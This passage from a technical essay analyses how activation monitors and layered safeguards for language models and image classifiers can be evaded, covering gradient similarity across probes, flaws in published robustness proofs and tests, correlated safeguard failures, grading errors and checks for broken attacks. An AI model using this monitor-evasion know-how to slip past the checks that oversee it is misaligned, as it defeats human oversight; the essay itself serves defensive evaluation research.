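If the probes' gradients are perpendicular, an attacker facing 25 probes must make a change five times as large as an attacker facing one. If the gradients have a similarity of 0.8, the change must be only 11% larger, and adding more probes can't raise this above 12%, because the ratio approaches 1/√r, where r is the similarity. Developers would gain more from lowering the similarity than from adding layers.

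In this symmetric case, defeating an averaging rule takes the same change as defeating an any-alarm rule. For a majority vote, the attacker needs to silence only 13 of the 25 probes, so 13 replaces k in the formula. The required change drops from 5 to 3.61 for perpendicular gradients. At a similarity of 0.8, the choice of rule hardly affects the attacker, because the required change drops only from 1.112 to 1.107.

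### Where the formula stops applying

The formula covers cosine similarities of zero or more, but gradients can also oppose each other, as in the two-pixel example above, where the similarity is −0.8. Probes with opposing gradients are much harder to evade together, and if their gradients are exactly opposite, their scores can't both fall.

Real margins also differ between layers. A layer whose score is barely above its threshold adds almost nothing to the change the attacker must make, while one with a very large margin can determine the size of the whole change. The gradients in a real network also shift as the picture changes, so the formula applies only near the starting point. Limiting the change to each pixel gives different numbers from limiting the Euclidean distance.

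The formula also leaves out the harmful outcome that the attack must produce. The change that produces a wrong label may conflict with the change that keeps the probes from firing, which can make a monitor harder to evade than the similarity among its probes would suggest.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how similar probes at different layers can be. Its linear probes use Gemma-3-27B's activations to predict which tasks the model prefers, so they are not harm monitors. The later layers' probe weights had cosine similarities of at least 0.5, and at least 0.8 between neighbors. Early probes were almost perpendicular to late ones. Suppose ten early and ten late probes had a similarity of 0.8 within each group and zero between the groups. Silencing all 20 would take a change of 1.56, compared with 1.11 if every pair had a similarity of 0.8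 and 4.47 if all 20 were perpendicular. The 20 probes would give little more protection than two perpendicular ones, which require a change of 1.41.

These similarities compare the probes' weights, but the formula needs the gradients with respect to the input, which can differ a lot from the weights in how similar they are across layers. Probes with perpendicular weights may respond to the same pixels, because the network computes later activations from earlier ones. Testers should therefore calculate each layer's gradient for a sample of inputs and compare those gradients.

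A developer could train probes to use different directions, but most of them may generalize poorly. The same study trained a probe at one layer, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted preferences almost as well as the first on familiar kinds of tasks, but did far worse on topics left out of training. If harm probes behave the same way, a monitor could have many dissimilar probes that all do well in ordinary tests, but only one that works on unfamiliar attacks.

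### Early attacks on combined detectors

The first systematic tests suggested that combining weak detectors adds little. He and colleagues combined their three detectors so that an alarm from any one of them flagged the input. They took the highest of the three scores and treated "detected" as one more label that the attack had to avoid. The average change needed to fool the system, measured in Euclidean distance, rose from 0.11 for the undefended classifier to 0.18 for the classifier with all three detectors. That is about 60% more, but still invisible to a person.

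They also attacked feature squeezing, a defense that runs the classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if any two outputs differ too much. Reducing the colors leaves no useful gradient, so the attack followed gradients from the other two versions and used the complete rule to decide which pictures to keep. On handwritten digits, evading the combination took a change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for color reduction alone. On small color photographs, it took 0.60, compared with 0.95. An attacker who beats the combination must also beat color reduction, so the combination can't really be easier to beat, and the attack on color reduction alone was probably not the best available.

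More members didn't help much in a later study either. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) examined ensembles of classifiers, each trained on images altered in a particular way, such as by rotation or compression. When the alterations were reversible, projected gradient descent against a single member reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to 33% on average. Two other attack methods did little damage when aimed at one member, but they reduced accuracy to about 70% and 20% when the researchers combined the changes computed for all the members.

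With irreversible alterations, accuracy stayed at about 50% regardless of the ensemble's size. But the researchers tested those ensembles only with attacks built on other models, so 50% may overstate their robustness.

One of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues studied in 2018 was a detector that read every layer. Ma and colleagues had designed it around a quantity called local intrinsic dimensionality. At each layer, it measures how far a picture's activations are from those of its nearest neighbors among clean pictures:

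dimensionality = −1 / average of log(distance to each neighbor / distance to the farthest one)

Three neighbors at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a value of about 1.4. Neighbors at 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 give about 19, because they are almost equally far away. Attacked pictures tended to have higher values than ordinary ones, and a small classifier combined the values from all the layers into one decision.

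Ma and colleagues tried to evade the detector by adding these values to an attack's loss, but the attack never succeeded, even with no limit on the size of the change. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the gradient, which is computed as if the picture's neighbors were fixed, although they change as the picture moves. They then ignored the detector and built pictures that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. With no pixel changed by more than 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector could hardly tell the attacked pictures from unaltered ones, labeling 97% of the attacked pictures and 98% of the unaltered ones harmless.

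Ma and colleagues told the researchers that they had not intended the method as a defense. The case still shows that a monitor that reads every layer can fail, even against an attacker who doesn't know about it. It also shows that a joint attack can mislead a tester if its objective is badly chosen, because such an attack did worse than one made with no knowledge of the detector.

### The AEGIS radius

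Some developers have tried to prove that a multi-layer monitor is robust. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) describes AEGIS, a monitor that detects prompt injections with one linear score at each of several layers. Its hard-voting mode raises an alarm when at least a set number of layers score above their thresholds. The default soft-voting mode puts the scores on a common scale and adds them.

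The proof concerns hard voting. For a safe input, each layer has a radius, the distance its activations would have to move to cross that layer's threshold. Suppose three layers have radii of 1, 2 and 4, and the quorum is two. Chen and colleagues claim that the whole monitor's radius is exactly the second-smallest radius, 2.

Their proof shows only that the radius is at least 2. A change shorter than that can cross at most one threshold, so it can't produce two votes. For the radius to be exactly 2, some change of length 2 would have to cross two thresholds, and the proof doesn't show that one exists. Chen and colleagues define the attack as a single change added to the activations at every layer. If the first two layers' scores depend on perpendicular directions, the shortest such change that crosses both thresholds has length √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. With 25 perpendicular directions, radii of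 1 and a quorum of 13, the claimed radius would be 1 and the true one 3.61. The claimed radius would be exact if the directions were parallel, or if the attacker could choose a separate change for each layer.

This mistake makes AEGIS look weaker than it is, but the radius is still not a conservative estimate of resistance to evasion, because it measures how far a safe input is from causing a false alarm. Evasion goes the other way, from an injection that the monitor would flag to one that it misses. A similar argument would give a minimum distance for evasion, but that distance would depend on how far injections are above the thresholds. Raising every threshold increases the radius for safe inputs but also makes injections easier to hide.

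The proof also covers only changes to the activations, but attackers edit text, and the network determines how far each edit moves the activations. If a small change to the input moved the activations 50 times as far, a radius of 2 in the activations would guarantee safety only for input changes smaller than 0.04. For text, it is unclear how to measure the size of a change, since replacing one word can alter the activations a great deal. A guarantee about inputs would need a proven limit on how far any permitted edit can move the activations, which the AEGIS proof lacks. The proof doesn't cover soft voting, AEGIS's default mode, either.

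The experiments don't fill these gaps, because Chen and colleagues ran no adaptive attack. They tested AEGIS on eight existing types of injection with standard settings, and two of those types had also supplied training examples. On the main model, AEGIS missed at most about 0.2% of injections. The paper's text gives a false-positive rate of 0.29%, but the results table gives 0.029, or 2.9%, and only the higher figure fits the reported accuracy of about 98.5%. AEGIS may be a good detector of known injections, but neither the proof nor the tests show how well it would work against someone trying to evade it.

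### Three layers and five token positions

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (May 2026) tested their monitor, Representation Trajectory Verification, against attackers who knew its design, calibration data and threshold. The monitor takes a measurement at five token positions in each of three layers of a language model and raises an alarm when the 15 numbers fit neither typical harmless prompts nor typical harmful ones. In the strongest adaptive test, 7% of attempts succeeded.

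This is one of the more encouraging results for a multi-layer monitor, though Derya and Sunar don't claim that using 15 numbers is enough to make a monitor hard to evade. If the numbers move together, they may amount to only a few separate conditions. The test used 100 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate runs from about 3% to 14%.

The attack was limited to 600 steps per prompt, and attempts used 514.5 on average, so many ended at or near the limit. Athalye and colleagues consider even a limit of several thousand steps too low to be a meaningful restriction. Successful attempts took 181 steps on average, so a little more time may not have been enough for the failed ones. This could be because the monitor is strong or because the attack got stuck, and longer runs and a different search method could help to distinguish the two.

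Derya and Sunar ran all their experiments on one model, Llama-3-8B, and chose the three layers to suit it. They note that a model with a different number of layers would need a new choice of layers, and they have not checked whether the monitor works as well on other models.

At a target false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor also caught only 58% of 50 prompts from PAIR, an attack not designed to evade it. The 42% it missed can't be compared directly with the 7% success rate of the strongest adaptive attack in the test, which counts only attempts that also drew a harmful answer. But an informed attacker could also use PAIR. If even a fifth of all PAIR prompts both escaped the monitor and drew a harmful answer, PAIR's success rate would be almost three times as high, and 7% would be far too low an estimate of the risk.

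## Measuring whether safeguards fail together

Developers usually run an activation monitor alongside other safeguards, such as a text classifier and the model's own training to refuse, and hope that one safeguard will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on how often the safeguards miss the same inputs, and testing them separately doesn't measure that.

### The assumption behind layering

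Safety engineers compare layered protections to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this idea, which they call defense in depth. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both.

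Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote settles any disagreement. This makes the system more reliable only if the programs tend to fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs don't fail independently.

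Detectors can fail together without sharing any design flaw, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose a tenth of attacks are hard, and each of two detectors misses 91% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest. Each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 8.3% of all attacks get past both detectors, about eight times the 1% that a developer would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

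### The joint miss rate

For two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that both miss is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. The formula follows from recording a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The product of the two results is 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. That average equals the product of the two individual miss rates plus the covariance. The covariance is r times the product of the two standard deviations, and a result that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

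With both miss rates at 0.1, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.09r. That gives 0.01 when r is 0, 0.055 when r is 0.5, and 0.1 when r is 1, at which point the second detector adds nothing.

If two detectors have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses (r) can't reach 1. When one misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 10%, r is at most 0.30. It reaches that value when the weaker detector misses every attack that the stronger one misses, so a low r doesn't rule out complete overlap.

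Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same actions. The safeguards decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, and the test included 560 actions they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent misses.

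This suggests that combining different kinds of detector helps more than adding another of the same kind. Judges from different companies still tended to miss the same actions. Improving one detector doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Extra rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the data were too limited to show that they fail independently. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

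### Three different quantities

With an attacker involved, "failing together" can mean several things. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study published in August and revised in November, separate three quantities:

- whether attacks can obtain the same harmful behaviors past each safeguard, when they target each one separately
- whether the safeguards miss the same input
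- whether an attack gets past the assembled system

A behavior here is a harmful request from a test collection, which an attack can phrase in many ways. Two safeguards can both be vulnerable on the same behavior, but to entirely different prompts. The invented results below show why a tester can't substitute one quantity for another. They cover four pairs of safeguards, with each pair tested on 100 behaviors.

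| Pair | Behaviors obtained past each safeguard separately | Prompts from those attacks that both safeguards miss | Behaviors obtained past both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 60 | 0% | 60 |
| C | 60 | 80% | 60 |
| D | 20 | 0% | 0 |

Separate attacks on each safeguard give the same results for pairs A and B, so only an attack on the assembled system can distinguish them. No prompt gets past both safeguards in A. Some prompts do in B, but the separate attacks were not designed to find them. Pairs B and C are equally weak when assembled, although the prompts from separate attacks make B's safeguards appear complementary. Pairs A and D are equally strong when assembled, even though separate attacks obtained three times as many behaviors from A as from D.

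### Seven safeguards and two models

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards. Two were filters that look for statistically unusual text, and two were probes, one on an early layer and one on a middle layer. The others were a guard model that classifies text, an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and an aggregator that answers several altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority. The researchers mainly used Vicuna-7B, which is fairly easy to get harmful answers from, and repeated the tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses much more often.

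The researchers attacked each safeguard separately on 100 harmful behaviors, in three independent runs, and then attacked the full system and several smaller combinations. Most results come from an automated search that tried a median of 720 prompts per behavior. On the main model, they also used a rewriting attack, in which a language model revises its own prompts, and which tried a median of only 24 per behavior.

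### Agreement with no safeguard

Some behaviors are easy to obtain from the model whatever safeguard protects it, so an attack can succeed on the same behaviors against two safeguards even if they share no weakness. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search attack three times against the main model with no safeguard. The correlation between runs averaged 0.620.

The search succeeded on 74% of behaviors in these runs. By the formula above, two runs with a correlation of 0.62 would both succeed on about 67% of behaviors, compared with 55% if they were independent. These runs had no safeguards, so a shared weakness in safeguards can't explain any of this agreement.

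Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs were above the baseline of 0.620, but by no more than 0.026. The three estimates behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so no pair was distinguishably above it. The conclusion was the same for the rewriting attack, which had a much lower baseline of 0.296.

The safeguards' failures were still far from independent, mostly because some behaviors were easier to obtain than others. Controlling for each behavior's success rate without safeguards removed 71% of the average correlation, and a statistical model of difficulty accounted for 83%.

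The result also does not show that every pair is equally diverse. A typical 95% confidence interval for one pair in one run was 0.34 wide, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between pairs. Reducing that width to 0.1 would take roughly 12 times as many behaviors.

The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110, but these low values don't show that the guard complements the other safeguards well. Attacks got past the guard on only 3% of behaviors, compared with 72% for one of the text filters. With rates that far apart, the correlation can't exceed 0.11. This pair reached that limit, which means that nearly every behavior that got past the guard also got past the filter.

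### Errors in grading

All of these figures depend on an AI grader that labeled each answer as harmful or harmless. When the researchers sent it identical requests, it gave different labels in 4.7% of pairs, so they had it judge each answer five times and used the majority label. When they split one run's judgments into two sets, the labels from the two sets had a correlation of 0.926. Inconsistent grading therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 0.620 and perfect agreement, and most of the rest comes from randomness in the attack.

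The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, many from successful attacks. A second grader labeled 167 of these harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the search attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for every safeguard except the guard.

One of the researchers then labeled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and considered 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 under the AI labels. The AI labels missed 31% of the answers the researcher considered harmful, and the researcher considered 15% of the answers with a harmful AI label harmless. Most of the sample was answers the grader had declined to judge or had judged inconsistently, so these error rates are probably higher than those for the whole study. Replacing the AI labels with the human ones raised attack success by up to 6 points and left no pair above the baseline.

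*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found mainly the opposite error. It compared AI graders with 6,642 human labels and concluded that the graders often overstate attack success. In one comparison, the attack that looked most successful was the least successful after correction for grading errors. That attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if the grader accepts any one of them. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 300 harmless answers have a 95% chance of producing at least one false success.

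The two findings are compatible, partly because the studies chose different answers for people to check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only answers that one AI grader had already marked harmful, so it couldn't find harmful answers that the grader had missed. To learn whether a grader makes a monitor look too strong or too weak, a tester needs people to check both the answers the grader marked harmless and those it marked harmful.

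### The same prompts for every safeguard

To test whether safeguards miss the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. They took these from one run of the search attack, 100 from the search against each of the seven safeguards and 100 from the search with no safeguard.

On the main model, one text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, so both always returned the unprotected model's answer. The correlation therefore doesn't show that they detect the same thing. Four of the seven safeguards left at least 96% of the answers unchanged. Comparing each safeguard with the unprotected model on the same prompts shows how often it changes an answer, which can't be seen from the correlation between safeguards.

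The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests in their original wording, but none in any of the three runs after the search had optimized prompts against it. The early-layer probe blocked 21% of the original requests and none of the optimized ones.

On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts from that model's attacks. But its successes and failures correlated at 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because most of the prompts it blocked wouldn't have produced a harmful answer anyway. The 64% block rate is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the probe prevented.

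### How much the guard model helped

On the main model, the guard model reduced the search attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. No other safeguard brought it below 65%. Under the rewriting attack, 19% of attempts succeeded against the guard, although that attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the rewriting attack's attempts failed against the guard. But 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard made little difference against this attack. The instruction to refuse reduced the attack's success rate from 22% to 7%, although it had made no measurable difference against the search attack. A developer who tested with the search attack alone would have kept the guard and probably discarded the instruction.

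### Attacking the assembled system

The simplest way to predict how a combination will perform is to count the behaviors on which the separate attacks beat every member. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with direct attacks on the combination. The search attack's success rates on the main model were:

| Combination | Best member alone | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
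| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| The two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| The two text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |

Six safeguards together did better than the best of them alone, but by less than half the improvement predicted from the separate attacks. Neither two-member combination in the table beat its better member. With all seven, the guard left so little room for improvement that the test couldn't show whether the other six added anything.

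Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between safeguards, but the gap for the two probes has a simpler explanation. Neither probe blocked any optimized prompts in the separate tests, so attacking both together is much like attacking the unprotected model once, which succeeds 74% of the time. The prediction counts only behaviors on which two separate attacks both succeeded. As calculated earlier, that would be about 67% even with no safeguards, which is also the figure predicted for the probes. The prediction overestimates protection because it treats attacks that failed by chance as if the probes had stopped them. The same effect probably explains part of the gap for the six safeguards.

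An earlier version of the study reported the opposite pattern. Separate attacks predicted a 19% success rate against six safeguards, but a direct attack never succeeded because the search found no prompt that got past all six. The revised version used different thresholds and seeded the searches differently, so it is unclear why the result changed. Readers of the earlier version could easily have taken the failed search as evidence that the combination was very strong.

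### False refusals

Overlap between safeguards helps on harmless inputs because fewer of them are blocked in total, as with layers under an any-alarm rule. By the formula above, two detectors that each flag 10% of harmless inputs together block 19% when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, separately and together, on 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Without any safeguards, the main model refused 8% of the requests. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60% of the requests, so the researchers estimated that the full system would refuse 60%. It refused 83%, including 23 requests that the model had not refused with any single safeguard.

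Interactions do explain the difference here, because the instruction to refuse and the aggregator both change how the model generates its answer and together can cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the estimated refusal rate was 90%, but the assembled system refused 398. The guard model alone refused 26% of the 100 requests and let 3% of search attacks succeed. Adding the other six safeguards more than tripled the false refusals, with no measurable gain in security.

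### What the study leaves open

Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion weights, and each attack was a single message rather than a conversation, so the success rates can't predict how current systems would perform. The method also works only when attacks sometimes succeed. On Llama-2 with no safeguard, the search succeeded on about 15 behaviors in 100, and the three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, which was too unstable to compare pairs against. Stronger safeguards and models make this problem worse because they leave fewer failures to correlate.

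The study also provides little evidence about monitors that read many layers. Only two of its seven safeguards were probes. They had the highest correlation of any pair, but they were trained on the same examples, and the early-layer probe was largely a topic detector: it distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The result doesn't show how two good harm probes on different layers would behave, or how much a trained decision rule over many layers would help. The similarity between the probes' gradients, discussed in the previous section, would be a more direct measure of how easily one change could evade both.

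Probes may be more useful when combined with a different kind of detector. Cunningham and colleagues found that their all-layer probe and a separate text classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two text classifiers did. Substantially fewer attacks succeeded against a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores than against either detector alone. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights worked almost as well. These were again recorded attacks, whereas an attacker who targets both detectors would look for prompts that both miss.

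## Checking that the attack works

A failed attack is evidence of a strong monitor only if the attack was working correctly. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a claim of robustness to a theorem and the tests behind it to a proof. A mistake in the proof removes the reason to believe the theorem, though the theorem may still be true.

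Testers can look for such mistakes with a series of checks. An image defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere is a good example to work through, because it combines random inputs with predictions from many layers. It is a classifier without a separate monitor, so the attacker only needs to make it output a wrong label.

### Noisy copies and many layers

The defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) is designed to imitate human sight, in which the eye moves constantly and sees most of a scene blurred. It makes four copies of each picture, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to 4. It shifts each copy at random by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and color, and adds random noise. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a strength of 0.1, about three times the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel (8/255, or 0.031).

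The network classifies all the copies together, and the defense also reads predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, many of the intermediate layers still predict a dog. They hoped that combining the layers' predictions would force an attacker to fool many layers at once.

The reported accuracy under attack was about 72% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. These figures rivaled those of the best defenses of the time, even though the model wasn't trained on attacked pictures. They were measured with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that aren't tailored to the defense.

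### The CrossMax rule

If a classifier averages its layers, one layer with an extreme score can decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted to prevent this and took the idea for their rule, CrossMax, from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. CrossMax works in three steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the top class's score from every class's score.
2. For each class, subtract the highest result that any layer now gives it.
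3. For each class, take the k-th highest result across the layers. The class with the largest value wins.

The released code uses the third-highest result, but the invented example below has only three layers, so it uses the second-highest. Its picture shows a cat, and an attacker has pushed layer 3 strongly towards "dog".

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, original scores | 5 | 3 | 0 |
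| Layer 2, original scores | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Layer 3, original scores | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| **Average of the original scores** | 4 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Layer 1 after both subtractions | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Layer 2 after both subtractions | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Layer 3 after both subtractions | −8 | 0 | −7 |
| **Second-highest result (CrossMax)** | 0 | −2 | −3 |

Averaging gives "dog" and CrossMax gives "cat", as its designers intended. But CrossMax also hides information from an attack that follows gradients. The cat result is 0 because layers 1 and 2 both rank cat first, and it stays at 0 after any small change to the scores, so its gradient is zero. The dog result depends only on layer 1, so its gradient gives the attack no information about the other two layers. If the attack raises layer 2's dog result from −3 to just above −2, the overall dog result depends on layer 2 instead, and the gradient changes abruptly.

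This switching makes the pictures that fool the defense harder to find, but it doesn't eliminate them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw it as an advantage because the attacker's target keeps changing. The random noise also makes the search harder, since each draw gives a different gradient.

### Fixing the randomness

Testers should first fix one random draw and use it both to build and to score the attack. For the ten-probe monitor, that means choosing three probes and using the same three throughout. Beating a fixed draw is much easier than beating the randomized monitor, so an attack that fails here is probably broken. Carlini and colleagues advise repairing it before going further.

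A monitor that reads many layers could also be strong without any randomness, like the two opposing probes in the section on joint attacks. The tester can check this by simplifying further, for instance by attacking a single layer or replacing the decision rule with an average. If the attack still fails, it may be failing for a reason unrelated to the defense's design. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked classifiers of marks on ballots, found that some were so confident that limited numerical precision made their gradients exactly zero. Using a different loss solved the problem.

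Once the attack beats one fixed draw, the tester restores the randomness gradually, for example with two possible sets of probes, then ten, then all 120. In the invented test described earlier, the attack succeeded on 81% of pictures when it knew the draw and on 45% when it didn't. A gradual decline from 81% to 45% would suggest that the randomness is making the task harder, while a drop to almost nothing when the second set is added would suggest that the attack is overfitting to one draw.

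*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) did something similar for Ensemble Everything Everywhere by plotting how the loss varied around a picture. The plot was full of spikes with the randomness on. Fixing a single draw made it much smoother but left a dip where an attack could get stuck. Averaging over many draws removed the large spikes and left small ones. The noise was therefore a major cause of the misleading gradients, but the remaining dip suggested it wasn't the only one.

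### Removing the limit on changes

Next, the tester removes the limit on how much the attack can change the picture. An unlimited attacker can replace the cat with an ordinary photograph of a dog, which a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% will usually let through. If the attack's success rate isn't close to 100%, the attack is therefore missing successes that exist. Carlini and colleagues point out that even a limit of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any picture plain gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that limit.

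Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran unlimited attacks on ten pictures for each of six published defenses. Two standard attacks each failed on at least two of the ten pictures for every defense. Pintor and colleagues concluded that the robustness measured with these attacks was unreliable. The check can't show how far the true robustness lies below the measured figure.

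Passing this check is weaker evidence. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked several defenses with a high limit and 400 steps, and all but one failed. It reasonably attributes the remaining defense's apparent robustness to gradient masking. But it also argues that when a model fails at high limits, its robustness at low limits is more likely to be genuine.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows that unlimited attacks can succeed even when gradients are misleading. Starting from a blank image and aiming for "cat", unlimited attacks on it produced a picture with recognizable cat features. Zhang and colleagues note that this had made gradient masking seem unlikely, yet the gradients were still misleading for attacks limited to 8/255. The unlimited attacks probably succeeded because a rough direction is good enough when an attack can make large changes.

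The tester should also raise the limit in stages. A larger limit includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the success rate should never fall as the limit rises. For one of the ballot classifiers it did fall, which was another sign that the attack wasn't working properly.

### Adding steps, samples and restarts

The tester then restores the limit and increases the attack budget until the results level off. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps. If more attacks succeed, the original run stopped too early. They also recommend at least ten random starting points. One defense that Pintor and colleagues examined was 48% accurate in its developers' test, which used ten steps, but 0% accurate with 100 steps.

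For randomized monitors, the tester should do the same with the number of draws averaged at each step. The tester should increase steps, draws and restarts together as well as separately, since more of one may help only when there is enough of another. Against Ensemble Everything Everywhere, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from averaging more than 100 samples per step. They checked this on 32 images, so each image counted for about three percentage points and they could have missed a small gain.

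A plateau shows that the attack has little more to gain from its current objective, but that objective may be wrong. The restarts that Dbouk and Shanbhag tried, for example, kept raising the average loss without causing any more errors.

### Comparing different attacks

An attack with access to gradients has more information than one without, so it should do better. If a cruder method succeeds where the main attack failed, the main attack needs improvement.

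Random search is the crudest method. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred pictures, starting with large changes and allowing only smaller ones after each success. Testers can also compare a single-step attack with a many-step one, and an attack on the real defense with pictures built against a similar undefended network. Stochastic activation pruning, described earlier, failed the last comparison. Testers should compare attacks picture by picture, because an attack that is better on average can still fail on pictures where a weaker one succeeds.

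Other attacks use the network's outputs instead of gradients. Some need the scores, while others need only the final label, which makes them slower but harder for gradient masking to block. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that existing attacks of this kind did poorly on randomized models. Their failure against a randomized monitor is therefore weak evidence that the monitor is robust, and it is better to run them on the version with a fixed draw as well.

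It also helps to vary the loss. Pintor and colleagues ran the same automated attack with two different losses against a defense that rejects suspicious pictures. One version reduced the defense's accuracy to 3%. The other couldn't get around the rejection and reduced accuracy only to 68%, so a tester who had run only that version would have thought the defense fairly strong.

### A model built to be vulnerable

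These comparisons can't reveal a successful change that every attack misses. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore developed a test in which the tester knows that a successful change exists. It works as follows for each picture:

1. Make many slightly altered copies that are well inside the limit, and at least one copy right at the limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original and the inner copies, and another label to the copy at the limit.
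3. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, run the original attack on the modified network and see whether it finds a permitted change that flips the label.
4. Run a random search with about the same number of tries, to check that the task isn't too easy.

The copy at the limit is a successful attack, so an attack method that finds none is too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues required a success rate of at least 95%.

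A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted change flips the label without setting off the detector. But the detector may rarely raise an alarm on this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. In the inverted version, the planted change sets off the detector, and the attack must find a change that flips the label and raises an alarm. An attack has to pass both versions to show that it can control the detector's response.

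Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses. For one of the remaining two, the original attack found a planted change only 4% of the time because a mistake in the code let part of the network change during the attack. After the researchers fixed the mistake and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted change, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%.

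The other was a detector whose developers had tested it with an attack that did not target the detector. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack pushed pictures away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The constructed test couldn't detect this, because the modified network labels every original picture correctly. In the other, random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be informative.

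An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses fell short of 95%. One was Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on Shan and colleagues' activation monitor, so a better attack on that monitor may exist.

Zhang and colleagues report that the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed only 60% of these constructed tests. It missed 40% of the changes known to exist, so its failure to find changes in the real defense was poor evidence that there were none. The 60% can't be used to correct the defense's reported accuracy, because the planted changes may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

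To adapt the method to a randomized monitor that reads many layers, a tester could keep the monitor's random draws and decision rule unchanged and plant a change that evades the monitor on nearly all held-out draws. Zimmermann and colleagues expect unusual defenses to need their own tests.

### Improving the attack

Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its released code and attacked 100 test pictures from each collection, with a limit of 8/255. They repeated each evaluation ten times because the defense is random. The average accuracies were:

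| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
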